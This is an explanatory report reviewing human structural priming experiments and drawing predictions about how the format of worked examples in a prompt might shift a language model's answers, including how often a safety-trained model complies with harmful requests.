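# What structural priming research predicts about how the format of demonstrations steers language models

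## What structural priming is and what a demonstration is

Structural priming is the tendency of speakers to reuse a sentence structure they have just encountered. A person who hears "The referee was punched by one of the fans" becomes somewhat more likely to use the passive in their next sentence, even if it is about something else. Many psychologists call the effect syntactic priming, and the field has used it since the 1980s to study how people store and use grammar. The term also covers repeated structures being easier to process, for example in reading, but most experiments concern what people say or write.

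Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do something that looks similar. They continue patterns in the text they receive, including the behaviour in worked examples that a user supplies. The human experiments may help predict how the presentation of such examples steers a model, but how much they help depends on what they measured.

### Bock's experiment

The psychologist Kathryn Bock published the classic experiment on structural priming in 1986. Her participants, who thought they were taking a memory test, repeated a sentence and then described an unrelated picture. *Structural Priming*, a review by Pickering and Ferreira (2008), gives some of the materials. The sentence might be active ("One of the fans punched the referee") or passive ("The referee was punched by one of the fans"), and the picture might show lightning striking a church. Speakers were more likely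 to say "the church is being struck by lightning" after a passive sentence and "lightning is striking the church" after an active one.

Bock found the same with sentences about giving, selling or reading something to someone, which English allows in two orders. A dealer can sell "some cocaine to an undercover agent", the prepositional object structure (PO), or sell "an undercover agent some cocaine", the double object structure (DO). Speakers more often said that a man in a picture was reading a story to the boy after a PO sentence, and that he was reading the boy a story after a DO sentence. Linguists call a pair of structures with nearly the same meaning an alternation. The active and passive form one alternation, and PO and DO form another, the dative alternation. The earlier sentence is the prime, and the later one, where the experimenter looks for the prime's influence, is the target.

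The memory test disguised the purpose of the experiment. *The Persistence of Structural Priming* (Bock and Griffin, 2000) describes a later version of the procedure, in which participants judged whether each sentence or picture had already appeared in the session. The experimenters told them that repeating the sentences and describing the pictures would help them remember. Long runs of unrelated sentences and pictures hid the pairs being tested. Participants could describe a picture however they liked, and they had no conversational partner to please by matching styles. The experimenters scored the structure of each description and ignored its wording. If the prime was "The car's windshield was struck by a brick", a description such as "The boy is being awakened by a noisy alarm" counted as a match.

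The concealment was meant to rule out other reasons for a speaker to repeat a structure. People had noticed repetition in ordinary talk before, but it was hard to say what caused it. Pickering and Ferreira recount a 1982 experiment in which Willem Levelt and Stephanie Kelter asked Dutch shopkeepers either "At what time does your shop close?" or "What time does your shop close?" The first question tended to bring answers like "At five o'clock", the second "Five o'clock". But the shopkeepers were answering a question, and may simply have been repeating its "at". In a study of recorded interviews, a passive in the previous five utterances strongly predicted a new passive, but the speaker may just have been keeping up a formal tone. Bock's unrelated pictures made such explanations much less likely.

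She also considered a subtler one. A passive puts the victim of an event first, so hearing one might draw a speaker's attention to the victim in the picture, and the passive would follow from that. In that case speakers should also have produced more sentences like "the church is burning", which puts the church first without being passive. They did not. The increase was confined to the structure of the prime. (Whether structure alone can account for it is still in dispute.)

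### How large the effect is

Jaeger and Snider (2007), in *Implicit Learning and Syntactic Persistence*, report that only 32 of the 170 active or passive descriptions in Bock's data (19%) were passive, and that actives, the more common choice, did not prime. This conflicts less with the results above than it seems to, because when only actives and passives are counted, a higher share of passives after passive primes is also a higher share of actives after active primes. To learn which prime caused the difference, an experimenter needs a third condition with no relevant prime.

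The starting rate also depends heavily on the pictures. In Bock and Griffin's study, students who described the pictures without primes used the passive in 42% of their active and passive sentences. A rise of ten percentage points from 19% is proportionally larger than the same rise from 42%, so researchers compare odds instead. The odds of a structure are its probability divided by the probability of the alternative, p / (1 − p). The odds ratio is the odds after a matching prime divided by the odds after a non-matching prime or at baseline, so a ratio of 1 means no priming. If speakers use the passive 34% of the time after passive primes and 20% of the time after active primes, the odds are 0.34/0.66, or about 0.52, and 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. The odds ratio is then a little over 2.

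The best estimate of the usual size comes from Mahowald, James and colleagues (2016), in *A meta-analysis of syntactic priming in language production*, who pooled the published experiments on healthy adults. They went through 2,096 records, found 73 suitable papers from 1986 to 2013, and after exclusions analysed 343 experimental conditions from 69 of them. Where prime and target shared no important word, the average odds ratio was 1.67. Where they did share one, it was 3.26. ("Shared" is generous here: the second group includes primes with a word related in meaning to one in the target, or a translation of it.)

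Multiplying the starting odds by the odds ratio gives the new odds, and dividing the new odds by one plus the new odds gives the new probability. If speakers choose a structure half the time, its odds are 1. An odds ratio of 1.67 raises the probability to 1.67/2.67, or 63%, and an odds ratio of 3.26 raises it to 77%. If speakers choose the structure 20% of the time, its odds are 0.25. The same ratios raise the odds to about 0.42 and 0.82, which are probabilities of about 29% and 45%.

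| Starting rate | After a prime with no shared word (odds × 1.67) | After a prime with a shared word (odds × 3.26) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 63% | 77% |
| 20% | 29% | 45% |
| 1% | 1.7% | 3.2% |

The last row is included for a later part of this report. A model with safety training may very rarely give a harmful answer to a given request, and a priming effect of the usual human size would leave that answer rare. Mahowald and colleagues excluded conditions in which a structure appeared less than 2% of the time, because odds ratios become inflated near zero, so the 1.7% is only arithmetic and not a finding about people, let alone models.

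The "starting rate" in the meta-analysis is the rate after the opposite prime. Mahowald and colleagues did not use neutral baselines, even when an experiment had one. Their ratios therefore compare the rates after two opposed primes, and the shift from a speaker's unprompted habit may well be smaller. Comparing these numbers with an experiment on a language model requires checking whether the model's baseline was an opposite example or no example.

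Mahowald and colleagues examined the distribution of p-values in the structural priming literature and found no sign of serious manipulation. They estimated that experiments on whether priming exists had an average statistical power of 82%. Power is the chance of detecting a real effect, and 80% is the customary minimum. Average power was only 53% for experiments on moderators, which are factors that make priming stronger or weaker, such as repeated words or a delay. The typical condition had 32 participants, each of whom saw six items. In simulations, even 400 participants with 72 items each were too few to detect a small moderator effect reliably.

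Research has firmly established that people repeat structures. But most of the interesting predictions about language models come from moderators, which are factors that change the size of this effect, such as delay or the rarity of the prime. Single experiments on moderators deserve less trust than those on the basic effect. Repeated words are the exception, since their effect is large enough to detect in modest experiments.

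Children show the effect as well. *A meta-analysis of syntactic priming experiments in children* (Kumarage, Donnelly and Kidd, 2024) combined 37 studies with 2,378 participants and found an odds ratio of about 4.2, enough to raise the use of a structure from 50% to 81%. Shared words affected the size of the effect in children, and the 4.2 is an overall figure, so the fairer adult comparison is probably the average over all conditions, with and without shared words, which is about 2.4. Comparing it with the adult 1.67 would exaggerate the difference between children and adults. Kumarage and colleagues, too, found that studies of moderators usually had too little statistical power.

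There are two main explanations for why priming happens. In the first, called leftover activation, a structure stays briefly active in memory after use, which makes it easier to pick again. In the second, called implicit learning, the system that builds sentences changes slightly and lastingly with each sentence a person processes, without the person being aware of it. The two explanations differ on how long priming should last and whether it should build up, and the evidence on both points comes later.

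### What a demonstration is

A language model predicts what comes next in a text by assigning a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To produce an answer, software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating until the answer is complete. The model's knowledge is stored in its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the predictions fit the training text. A base model has had only this training, while an instruction-tuned model has been trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

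A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, but its output can still change a great deal with the text in its prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning. For example, given the prompt "cheese: fromage; bread: pain; apple:", a capable model will very probably continue with "pomme", even though the prompt never mentions French or translation. The effect disappears if the user removes the two finished pairs. Each of these pairs is a demonstration, a worked example that usually consists of a request and an answer.

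A demonstration has content and a format. The content of the first pair is that the French for "cheese" is "fromage". The same content could be written as a sentence: "When a visitor asked for the French word for cheese, the guide told her that it was fromage." This keeps the request and the answer but changes the layout, the sentence structure and the speakers. The sentence also reports an exchange, whereas the bare pair looks like the start of a list for the model to continue. Changing the pair to "cheese: queso" keeps the format but changes the content, since the answer is now Spanish. Most real changes to a prompt alter both at once, which makes it hard to tell which one affected the model's output.

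A demonstration corresponds to the prime in a priming experiment, and the model's answer corresponds to the target. An experimenter can count answers of one kind and calculate an odds ratio, as with passives. But Bock took great care to hide any connection between prime and target, whereas a user puts demonstrations in a prompt because they bear on the request that follows. In this respect, a model given demonstrations is closer to the Dutch shopkeepers, who had good reason to fit their answers to the question.

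The mechanisms behind priming and demonstrations may or may not be related. Chang (2025), in the encyclopedia article *Syntactic Priming*, points out that the error-based learning some psychologists use to explain priming resembles the algorithms that train systems like ChatGPT. But training changes a model's weights and a demonstration doesn't, so if something like implicit learning happens within a prompt, it must work differently.

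### Choosing a form and choosing a behaviour

The larger difficulty is that the classic experiments depend on the alternative structures having nearly the same meaning. Mahowald and colleagues likewise restricted their analysis to pairs of structures "close to the same meaning". In the classic experiments, speakers describe a given picture and choose only the wording. They can say that lightning strikes the church or that the church is struck by lightning, and the choice has no practical consequences.

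Structural priming in the strict sense doesn't predict whether a model will give a safe answer or a harmful one, because the two differ in meaning and can share a structure. Suppose a user asks a model for a scam email. The model might reply "I'll write you the email" (DO) or "I'll write the email for you" (PO). This is a textbook alternation, and both replies help with the scam. The model might also reply "I won't write you the email", which is a refusal but has the same DO structure as the first reply. If a DO prime worked on the model as it works on people, it should favour the first and third replies over the second.

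Priming may extend beyond grammar. Pickering and Ferreira mention evidence that speakers repeat abstract aspects of meaning, and that the pattern of consonants and vowels in one word can prime the same pattern in another. They raise the possibility that every level of processing in speech shows priming. If they are right, a model that has just read several compliant answers might produce another because it is repeating that kind of answer. This is a large extrapolation, though, because none of those findings involves a decision about whether to do what someone asks, and none of the speakers had been trained to avoid one of the options.

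Harmful demonstrations can also affect a model in a more obvious way, through the information they contain. Five reckless answers are evidence about what sort of text the model is continuing and what sort of answer belongs there, and the model could use that evidence whatever the sentence structure or layout. So a rise in harmful answers after harmful demonstrations does not by itself show that priming or format is responsible. To test the effect of format, an experimenter has to keep the requests and answers in the demonstrations the same, change only how the prompt presents them, and count the harmful answers that follow. If the counts differ, format affects behaviour, but even an odds ratio similar to that found in people would not show that it does so for the same reasons.

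## Can sentence form alone be primed? Bock and Loebell's experiments and their critics

Bock's 1986 experiment left open what speakers repeat. Two passive sentences share a structure, but they also share the word "by" and a form of "be", and both put the person or thing affected by an event before its cause. If speakers repeat only these words or this emphasis, we can learn much less from priming research about the format of demonstrations.

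### Same structure, different meaning

Bock and Loebell (1990), in *Framing sentences*, looked for primes that had the same structure as the target but a different meaning. By structure they meant phrase structure, the way words group into phrases and phrases into a sentence. "The wealthy widow gave an old Mercedes to the church" has a subject, a verb, a noun phrase and a prepositional phrase. "The wealthy widow drove an old Mercedes to the church" has the same parts in the same order, but the church is the car's destination rather than its recipient.

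The difference in meaning had no visible effect. According to Ziegler and Snedeker (2018), speakers produced as many PO descriptions after the "drove" sentence as after the "gave" sentence, when each was compared with a DO prime ("The wealthy widow gave the church an old Mercedes").

A second experiment did the same for passives. In "The 747 was alerted by the airport's control tower", the tower acts on the plane. In "The 747 was landing by the airport's control tower", the plane acts and the tower is a location, so linguists call the sentence a locative. Speakers produced as many passives after locatives as after real passives.

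A third experiment tested another possible explanation, rhythm. "Susan brought a book to Stella" and "Susan brought a book to study" have the same metre, and both contain "to", but "to study" is a verb. Only the Stella sentence made speakers more likely to say things like "The girl is handing a paintbrush to the man". Bock and Loebell concluded that the frames speakers build for their sentences are "comparatively independent syntactic representations", separate from meaning and metre.

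One weakness of the argument is that it depends on finding no difference between two kinds of prime. Most experiments on moderators have low power, so "as many" in a single study from 1990 could hide a modest difference. The wording of the locatives was a bigger problem.

### Taking out "by" and "was"

Every locative in the second experiment contained "by" and a form of "be", like the passives and unlike the active sentences used for comparison. Bock and Loebell knew this, but they relied on an experiment Bock had published in 1989, in which "The secretary is baking a cake for her boss" primed descriptions with "to" just as effectively as "The secretary is taking a cake to her boss" did. They reasoned that if datives could be primed without a shared preposition, passives probably could be too.

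Ziegler, Bencini and colleagues (2019), in *How abstract is syntax?*, objected that the baking sentence also resembles its targets in meaning. Baking a cake for someone and taking a cake to someone are similar kinds of event, and linguists describe the event in a DO sentence differently. In 1990 nobody had shown that this sort of meaning could cause priming, but later experiments did. For example, people produced more sentences like "The farmer heaped the wagon with straw" after "The maid rubbed the table with polish" than after "The maid rubbed polish onto the table." All three have the same phrase structure, so structure can't explain the difference.

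Ziegler and colleagues therefore repeated the passive experiment but added locative primes without "by" or "be", such as "The 747 has landed near the airport control tower". They recruited 300 native English speakers online, who read sentences aloud and described pictures for what they were told was a memory test. Of the 100 sentences, 32 were primes. Half of each person's primes were active sentences, and the other half were of a single type, either passives, locatives with "by", or the new locatives.

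| Prime | Passives after this prime | Passives after active primes | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive ("was radioed by") | 30.8% | 23.7% | 1.43 |
| Locative with "by" ("was landing by") | 27.3% | 21.4% | 1.38 |
| Locative without "by" or "be" ("has landed near") | 20.0% | 20.8% | 0.95 |

(The odds ratios come straight from the percentages. They leave out the differences between speakers and pictures that the statistical model of Ziegler and colleagues took into account.)

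Locatives with "by" again primed about as well as passives. This replicated Bock and Loebell's finding in a large sample, including that it made no detectable difference whether the phrase after "by" named an actor or a place. But without "by" and "be" the effect disappeared. Ziegler and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses account for the same data. For the "near" locatives, the data favoured no priming over priming by about 44 to 1, while in the other two conditions they favoured priming by more than 150 to 1.

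This is strong evidence that the locatives in the 1990 experiment worked at least partly because of their wording. Ziegler and colleagues removed "by" and "be" together, however, so the result doesn't show which wording was responsible. They lean towards the idea that speakers store some structures with specific words already in them, such as a "by" phrase rather than a phrase with a slot for any preposition. The "to study" result supports this idea, since "to" had no effect when it did a different grammatical job, and so does a 2003 experiment by Victor Ferreira. Speakers included the optional "that" in sentences like "The mechanic mentioned that the car could use a tune-up" more often after a sentence that used "that" in the same way, but not after "The company insured that farm", where "that" points to a farm.

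It is also uncertain whether locatives and passives share a phrase structure, because linguists disagree about the structure of the passive. If they don't share one, the failure of "has landed near" to prime passives is unsurprising and is weak evidence about whether structure alone can prime. Ziegler and colleagues reply that no theory gives "by" and "near" different structures, so the success of the "by" locatives can't count as evidence for abstract structure either way. That seems right, but it only removes an argument for abstract priming, which they say they cannot rule out.

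### What is left of the case for abstract structure

In *An experimental approach to linguistic representation*, Branigan and Pickering (2017) argue for a level of structure that contains neither words nor meaning. Several of their arguments bear on the experiment with "near", although it came two years later. They cite Bock's "for" sentences, the "to study" control, and priming between passives about very different events, such as a king being ignored by a bear and a doctor getting licked by a cow. However, similar meaning could explain the priming from the "for" sentences, and the passives all contain "by".

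Other experiments avoid shared words. Spanish passives prime English ones in bilingual speakers, and short passives such as "The girls are being shocked" prime full passives with a "by" phrase. Ziegler and colleagues answer that all these passives make the person or thing affected the topic, and that speakers may be repeating this emphasis. They point out that Dutch speakers produced more passives after sentences like "The one who he is hitting is the cowboy", which isn't a passive but has the same emphasis.

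Later versions of the "drove" experiment used primes without "to". "The girl dragged the bucket around the doctor" still led to more PO descriptions than a DO prime did. But the DO prime was the only comparison, so perhaps the "dragged" sentence had no effect and the DO prime reduced PO descriptions.

The best evidence that sentence form alone can be primed comes from word order. Dutch speakers can say the equivalent of "because the road was blocked" or "because the road blocked was", with no difference in meaning, and they tend to repeat the order they have just encountered. English speakers who have read "The burglars broke the door down" are more likely to say that high prices "scared the customers off" than that they "scared off the customers". Ziegler and colleagues accept that shared words and emphasis don't easily explain these results. They suggest that rhythm might, though they call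 the evidence for rhythmic priming mixed. Bock and Loebell's Stella experiment also counts against that explanation.

The two sides are closer than the dispute suggests. Branigan and Pickering accept that meaning and emphasis can also be primed, and assign them to a separate level. Ziegler, Snedeker and Wittenberg (2017), in *Priming is swell but its far from simple*, replied that the usual alternations "perfectly confound" structure with the roles people play in an event. In their view, almost anything about language can be primed under the right conditions, so finding an effect is more informative than failing to find one. This caution also applies to the later failure to find priming with "near", but less than usual, because locatives with "by" produced priming in the same task with the same pictures. Lester, Du Bois and colleagues (2017) also doubted that grammar is independent of vocabulary,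 drawing on studies of large text collections. The critics have not given up the method. In *Structural Priming in Sentence Production* (2025), Bencini still recommends priming for studying how people represent sentences, six years after she co-wrote the experiment with "near".

Structure probably has some priming effect of its own, and the best evidence for this comes from word order. For passives, the effect seems to also require small shared words or a shared emphasis. A prediction about language models is therefore safer if the demonstrations and the expected answer share some of this wording as well as their structure.

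### Primes that make no sense

If structure has its own effect, even an anomalous sentence should be able to prime. Ivanova, Pickering and colleagues (2012) tested this in three experiments with faulty verbs, reported in *The comprehension of anomalous sentences*. Some primes had an invented verb, as in "The waitress brunks the book to the monk", and others had a real verb that cannot take these objects, as in "The waitress exists the book to the monk". Both kinds primed as strongly as well-formed sentences. When the prime's verb had the wrong ending, repeating that verb in the target still produced the usual extra priming.

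Priming doesn't seem to require that people accept the prime as true, or as proper English. In ordinary priming experiments, speakers have no reason to think that the referee really was punched, and nobody can believe that a waitress existed a book to a monk, since it isn't clear what that would mean. But speakers could still work out who did something to whom, and in that limited sense they may have understood even the waitress sentences.

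Christianson, Luke and Ferreira (2010), in *Effects of Plausibility on Structural Priming*, found that priming can reverse when sentences are grammatical but implausible. Their participants heard sentences such as "The angler was caught by the fish", answered a question about who caught whom, and described a picture. Plausible passives primed passives as usual. With implausible sentences, people used more passives after the active "The fish caught the angler" than after the passive "The angler was caught by the fish". Christianson and colleagues think that listeners partly repaired the sentence into something more sensible. In the repaired version of "The fish caught the angler", the fish is the thing caught and still comes first, as it would in a passive.

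The evidence for this reversal is thin. Passives made up less than about 5.5% of descriptions in every condition, which for 72 people describing 24 pictures each means fewer than a hundred passives in the whole experiment. The result also didn't depend on whether people answered the question correctly, which weakens an explanation based on misunderstanding. Still, the two studies are compatible. "The waitress exists the book to the monk" has no obvious sensible version with a different structure, so a listener who tries to repair it will probably keep its form. The angler sentence does have such a version, because swapping the roles makes it ordinary. Nonsense may therefore not affect priming unless it makes people reconstruct the prime as a different sentence.

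### A prediction about demonstrations

Everything in this part is an inference by analogy. The experiments above involved no language models or harmful answers, and the experimenters didn't tell participants to ignore any prime.

If form alone has an effect, demonstrations should shift the form of a model's answer even when they have nothing else in common with it. For example, after several geography questions with passive answers, such as "The lake is fed by two rivers", a model asked who founded a company should answer in the passive more often than it would after active answers, such as "Two rivers feed the lake". Following the critics, one could also use passives without a "by" phrase, such as "The valley was flooded in 1953", and measure how much of the shift remains. (A later section describes experiments that directly examine the role of such small words in language models.) A single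 prime shifted speakers' choices in the 2019 experiment by only six or seven percentage points, so a complete change of style after one demonstration would suggest some other cause.

A label that tells the model to disregard the demonstrations, such as "The answers below are wrong", should leave most of their effect on sentence structure in place. This prediction is by analogy with Ivanova's participants, who had good reason to reject the primes as English but still carried over their structures. The prediction is weaker for a label such as "Do not write like this", because an instruction-tuned model may well follow an instruction about form. None of the human experiments discussed here included a comparable instruction. A label might also lead the model to treat the example as a different sentence, as listeners may have done with the angler and the fish, which could shrink the effect.

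The form of demonstrations should make harmful answers more likely only if the model's answers in that form are already more often harmful. There is no reason to expect passive demonstrations about lakes to make a model more willing to write a scam email. A numbered list of steps might be different. Suppose, using invented rates, that a model begins its answer to some harmful request with a numbered list 20% of the time, and that it complies in 10% of those answers and 1% of all others. It then complies in 0.20 × 10% + 0.80 × 1% = 2.8% of cases. Suppose also that harmless demonstrations with numbered steps affect compliance only through the layout. If they raise the odds of a list by the average human odds ratio of 1.67, the share of lists rises to 29% and compliance rises to 0.29 × 10% + 0.71 × 1%, or about 3.6%. If the model complied equally often with and without a list, the demonstrations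 would change only the layout of its answers.

The prediction about labels does not extend to harm that spreads through the content of the demonstrations. If harmful answers serve as evidence of what belongs in the text, labeling them as bad examples changes that evidence and should make a large difference. An experimenter can therefore distinguish the two routes by adding such a label and measuring both the form of the model's answers and how often they are harmful. The demonstrations' sentence structures and layouts should largely persist either way, but harmful answers should become rarer if the harm spreads through content and persist if it is tied to form.

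## How long priming lasts and why repeated words strengthen it only briefly

In most of the experiments described so far, people produced the target straight after the prime. A demonstration in a prompt can be much further from the answer it influences. A user might open a conversation with five worked examples and ask the relevant question twenty messages later.

Testing priming after a delay also helps to distinguish its two main explanations, leftover activation and implicit learning. Activation fades fast, and in one influential model of speech, 87% of it is gone after one second and the rest after two. A few unrelated sentences should therefore eliminate priming if it is leftover activation, but make little difference if it is implicit learning.

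### Ten sentences later

Bock and Griffin tested this in their disguised memory test by varying the lag, the number of unrelated sentences between prime and target. These filler sentences, such as "The books were expensive", had neither of the competing structures, and the primes shared no important words with the likely descriptions of the pictures.

In the first experiment, 72 students described pictures, each separated from its prime by zero, one or two fillers. They used passives and prepositional-object (PO) sentences more often after primes with the same structure than after primes with the opposite one. The difference was 5 percentage points with no filler, 8 with one and 7 with two.

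The second experiment had 144 students and lags of zero, four and ten. At the longest lag, at least 72 seconds passed on average between the start of the prime and the start of the description. Every trial contained ten fillers, and only the position of the prime among them changed between lags.

| Fillers between prime and picture | PO after PO prime | PO after DO prime | Passive after passive prime | Passive after active prime |
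|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 38% | 72% | 56% |
| 4 | 43% | 36% | 58% | 63% |
| 10 | 48% | 38% | 62% | 57% |

Priming barely changed for the dative sentences. The odds ratio was about 1.6 with no filler sentences and 1.5 with ten. For the passives, priming reversed with four filler sentences and returned with ten. Chance seems the most likely explanation, since it is hard to think of a mechanism that would produce this pattern.

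The experiment is stronger evidence that priming survives ten filler sentences than that it stays equally strong. Averaged over both kinds of sentence, the effect fell from 14 percentage points with no filler to between 7 and 8 with ten filler sentences. This drop wasn't statistically significant, but each student described only one picture per condition, so the experiment could easily have missed a real decline of that size. Still, even if the effect did halve, it did so over more than a minute, and leftover activation fades far faster than that. When one word primes a related word, a single unrelated word in between reduces the effect by 30% to almost 100%.

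Bock and Griffin also included neutral primes, which had neither structure. Across all lags, students used the passive or PO form 55% of the time after a matching prime, 52% after a neutral one and 48% after an opposite one. A single prime therefore shifted their choices by only three or four percentage points from the neutral rate.

### Rapid decay in writing

A year earlier, Branigan, Pickering and Cleland (1999), in *Syntactic priming in written production*, had instead found that priming faded quickly. Their participants wrote endings for unfinished sentences. "The woman sent the insurance claim ..." almost forces a PO ending, such as "to the company", while "The woman sent the insurance company ..." prompts a DO ending, such as "the claim". The next fragment, "The fan sent ...", allows either. People strongly tended to repeat the structure when the two fragments were adjacent. With one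 unrelated fragment in between, such as "The boy laughed ...", the tendency was weak and non-significant, and with four it was gone.

Bock and Griffin's participants spoke about an event they could see, whereas participants in the other study wrote about one they had to invent. Bock and Griffin's participants also believed they had to remember the sentences, which might have kept the structures in mind for longer.

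Branigan, Pickering and colleagues (2000), in *Syntactic priming in spoken production*, narrowed down the cause of the decay by having 60 people complete similar fragments aloud, without a memory test. One group went directly from prime to target, a second spent eight seconds on an unrelated fragment in between, and a third spent the same time looking at a row of asterisks. Priming was 21.5 percentage points with no delay, 17 with the extra fragment and 19.5 with the asterisks, and these differences were not significant. So neither the completion task nor the missing memory test could explain the decay, and the researchers concluded that writing was responsible. Writing is slower and takes more effort, which leaves time for other influences on the choice of structure.

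Bock and Griffin had suggested instead that priming faded in the written experiment because prime and target shared a verb ("sent" and "sent"), and people's memory for particular words fades quickly. The Dutch shopkeepers fit this idea, since they stopped echoing the "at" of the question when the caller added another clause ("because I have to come in specially, do you see?"). Some of the apparent decay of structural priming may therefore be the decay of memory for words.

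### The lexical boost

*The Representation of Verbs* (Pickering and Branigan, 1998) introduced the written completion task to measure how much a repeated verb adds to priming. Its 36 participants completed a fragment such as "The racing driver showed the helpful mechanic ..." and then "The patient showed ...". In half of the trials, the prime had a different verb ("The racing driver gave the helpful mechanic ..."). Participants tended to repeat the structure in both cases, but the effect was 17.2 percentage points with the same verb and 4.4 with a different one. The odds ratios are about 2.8 and 1.3 if we exclude endings that were neither PO nor DO.

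This increase is called the lexical boost. Pickering and Branigan explained it with a network that links each verb's entry to the structures the verb can take. Completing a sentence with "showed" in the DO structure leaves some activation in that structure, which makes it easier to use with any verb. It also leaves some in the link between "show" and the DO structure, which helps only if "show" comes up again. Changing the verb's form made no reliable difference. "Was showing" primed "showed" at least as well as "showed" did, so the link seems to belong to the verb rather than to any one form of it.

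Repeating the verb is not the only way to get a large effect. In another of their experiments, 64 people completed two primes with the same structure but different verbs, followed by a target with a third verb. The effect was about 19 points, roughly what one prime with a repeated verb had produced. (These were different people and different sentences, so the comparison is loose.)

If all priming were leftover activation, as in this network, the boost from a repeated verb should fade together with the rest of the effect. Hartsuiker, Bernolet and colleagues (2008), in *Syntactic priming persists while the lexical boost decays*, tested this in spoken and written dialogues by varying the lag between prime and target and whether the verb was repeated. The boost appeared when the target immediately followed the prime but had largely gone after two or more fillers, while priming without a repeated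 verb remained robust across as many as six. Branigan and McLean (2016), in *What children learn from adults' utterances*, found the same pattern in children aged three and four, whose boost disappeared after two intervening utterances while abstract priming persisted.

Priming followed the same pattern in speech and writing, so writing alone can't explain why it decays. More likely, the boost from repeating the verb faded in the 1999 study and left very little priming. In the same kind of task, priming was only 4.4 points when the verbs differed, and a small experiment could easily miss an effect of that size. But this doesn't explain why the spoken version, which also repeated its verbs, lost very little priming after one intervening sentence. Perhaps the boost can survive one sentence but not two.

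### Two kinds of memory

Many psychologists now think that priming involves both implicit learning and explicit memory, the kind that lets a person consciously recall what somebody just said. On this view, a repeated word serves as a reminder. A speaker about to use "show" recalls the last sentence that contained it, along with that sentence's structure. Because people forget exact wording within seconds, the reminder soon stops working.

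Zhang, Bernolet and Hartsuiker (2020), in *The role of explicit memory in syntactic persistence*, trace this view to a computer model built by Franklin Chang and his colleagues. The model learned from its prediction errors and reproduced lasting priming, but it couldn't reproduce the boost from repeated words, so they suggested that explicit memory produced the boost. This explanation was ad hoc at first, and some researchers doubted it, but it can be tested.

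People with anterograde amnesia quickly forget new facts and events but can still acquire skills such as playing a new piano piece, so they provide one test of whether priming depends on explicit memory. In a 2008 study that Chang cites as key evidence, Victor Ferreira, Kathryn Bock and two colleagues had amnesic patients repeat prime sentences, then up to ten neutral sentences, and then describe pictures. The patients showed as much priming as healthy speakers, although they were very poor at recognising the primes afterwards. Structural priming therefore does not require explicit memory of the prime.

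Data from healthy speakers agree with this. Bock and Griffin re-examined an earlier experiment that ended with a recognition test. Speakers recognised the form of a prime 66% of the time overall, and 67% of the time when the prime had influenced their description. If priming depended on remembering the sentence, the second figure should have been clearly higher, though Bock and Griffin point out that this is a weak test.

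A later study of amnesia is harder to interpret. *The role of nondeclarative memory in the skill for language* reports clear priming of passives (12.6%) in patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, which severely damages memory for facts and events, but none in the healthy comparison group. The researchers suggest that the two kinds of memory interfered with each other in healthy people. That may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and a task that fails to find priming in healthy adults is a questionable way to measure it in patients.

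None of these studies rules out a contribution from explicit memory when it works normally. Zhang and colleagues tested for one using the Dutch equivalents of "the pirate's hat" and "the hat of the pirate". Participants in the priming experiments could choose either form, while those in matching memory experiments were told to remember the form of the previous sentence and reuse it. Repeating the main noun increased priming and improved memory by similar amounts, as expected if the noun boosts priming by reminding people of the previous sentence.

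Zhang and colleagues also had participants solve easy or hard arithmetic problems between prime and target. The interval was the same length in both cases, so any difference had to come from the effort. In the first pair of experiments, difficulty had no effect. In the second pair, which used a stronger contrast between easy and hard, the hard problems reduced both priming and memory. A memory that needs attention to maintain it would explain this result, but activation that fades with time would not. The support is modest, however, because only the second pair of experiments showed the effect.

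Memory may also contribute to priming when no words are repeated. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments by Sarah Bernolet and others in which priming without repeated words dropped quickly after two and six fillers, about as fast as people's memory for the structures. Other similarities, such as the kind of event in the picture, may remind speakers of a prime. If so, part of the abstract effect is also short-lived, and only what remains after several sentences is implicit learning. The drop from 14 points to between 7 and 8 in Bock and Griffin's second experiment would fit this explanation, if the drop was real.

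### Does the boost really disappear?

Most of the studies that found a brief boost used a single prime. *The lexical boost persists across intervening utterances with sufficient priming input*, a conference poster from 2022, reports experiments with one and two primes. Participants named pictures with phrases such as "the underlined cat" or "the cat that is underlined", and always read two unrelated phrases before the target. After one prime, the priming effect was 16 points when the noun was repeated and 17 when it wasn't, so there was no boost. After two primes, it was 27 points with a repeated noun and 17 without. Each experiment had 56 participants.

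The researchers attribute this to interference. Speakers know only a few structures for a given message, but they have met thousands of pairings of a word with a structure. Other pairings therefore interfere more with memory for a single new pairing than other structures do with memory for a single new use of a structure. A second prime makes the new pairing easier to distinguish. If this is correct, the boost and abstract priming may rely on the same kind of memory but differ in how much exposure they need to last. One poster isn't enough to overturn the older account, but the result matters for prompts because they often contain several demonstrations.

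*Structural Priming Treatment in Aphasia* (van Boxtel, Rainey and colleagues, 2025) also found a benefit from repeated verbs that lasted much longer than a few sentences. The study used priming as therapy for 24 people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and gave the same training to 16 healthy people of similar age. Over three to six sessions, participants read pairs of primes aloud and then completed a target, sometimes with the same verb throughout and sometimes with different verbs. A day and a week later, both groups were better at producing passives and DO sentences, including sentences they had not practised. The healthy group gained more from training with repeated verbs, while the patients gained more from training with different verbs.

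The result for healthy people seems to conflict with a boost that vanishes within two sentences. But repeated verbs may have helped people produce the structure more often during training, and that practice could have had a lasting effect through ordinary implicit learning. In the same study, people with better implicit memory gained more in both groups, while better explicit memory helped only the healthy participants, which fits the two-process view. However, van Boxtel and colleagues point to recent experiments, some using brain recordings, that detected effects of repeated words after several fillers. Some researchers take these results as a sign that a single implicit mechanism produces both effects.

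The strength of priming also depends on which word is repeated. Qian, Cheng and Yu (2026), in *Existential priming in L2 Chinese*, studied English-speaking students in Nanjing who were learning Mandarin, using sentences like "On the table lies a book". Repeating the verb increased priming the most. Repeating the location at the start also increased it, but repeating the noun at the end had no reliable effect. Students with better Chinese showed the same pattern as weaker ones. Qian and colleagues did not vary the lag, so their results don't show how long the boost lasts.

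### Predictions about distance and shared words

If demonstrations work on language models as primes work on people, their general pattern should outlast intervening text. If a prompt has several demonstrations in the DO structure, then ten neutral exchanges that use neither DO nor PO, and then a request that allows either, the model should still favour DO, with at least half of the original effect left. A useful control, suggested by Bock and Griffin's design, is to put the neutral exchanges before the demonstrations in one version of the prompt and after them in the other, so that the distance between the demonstrations and the request changes but the length of the prompt does not.

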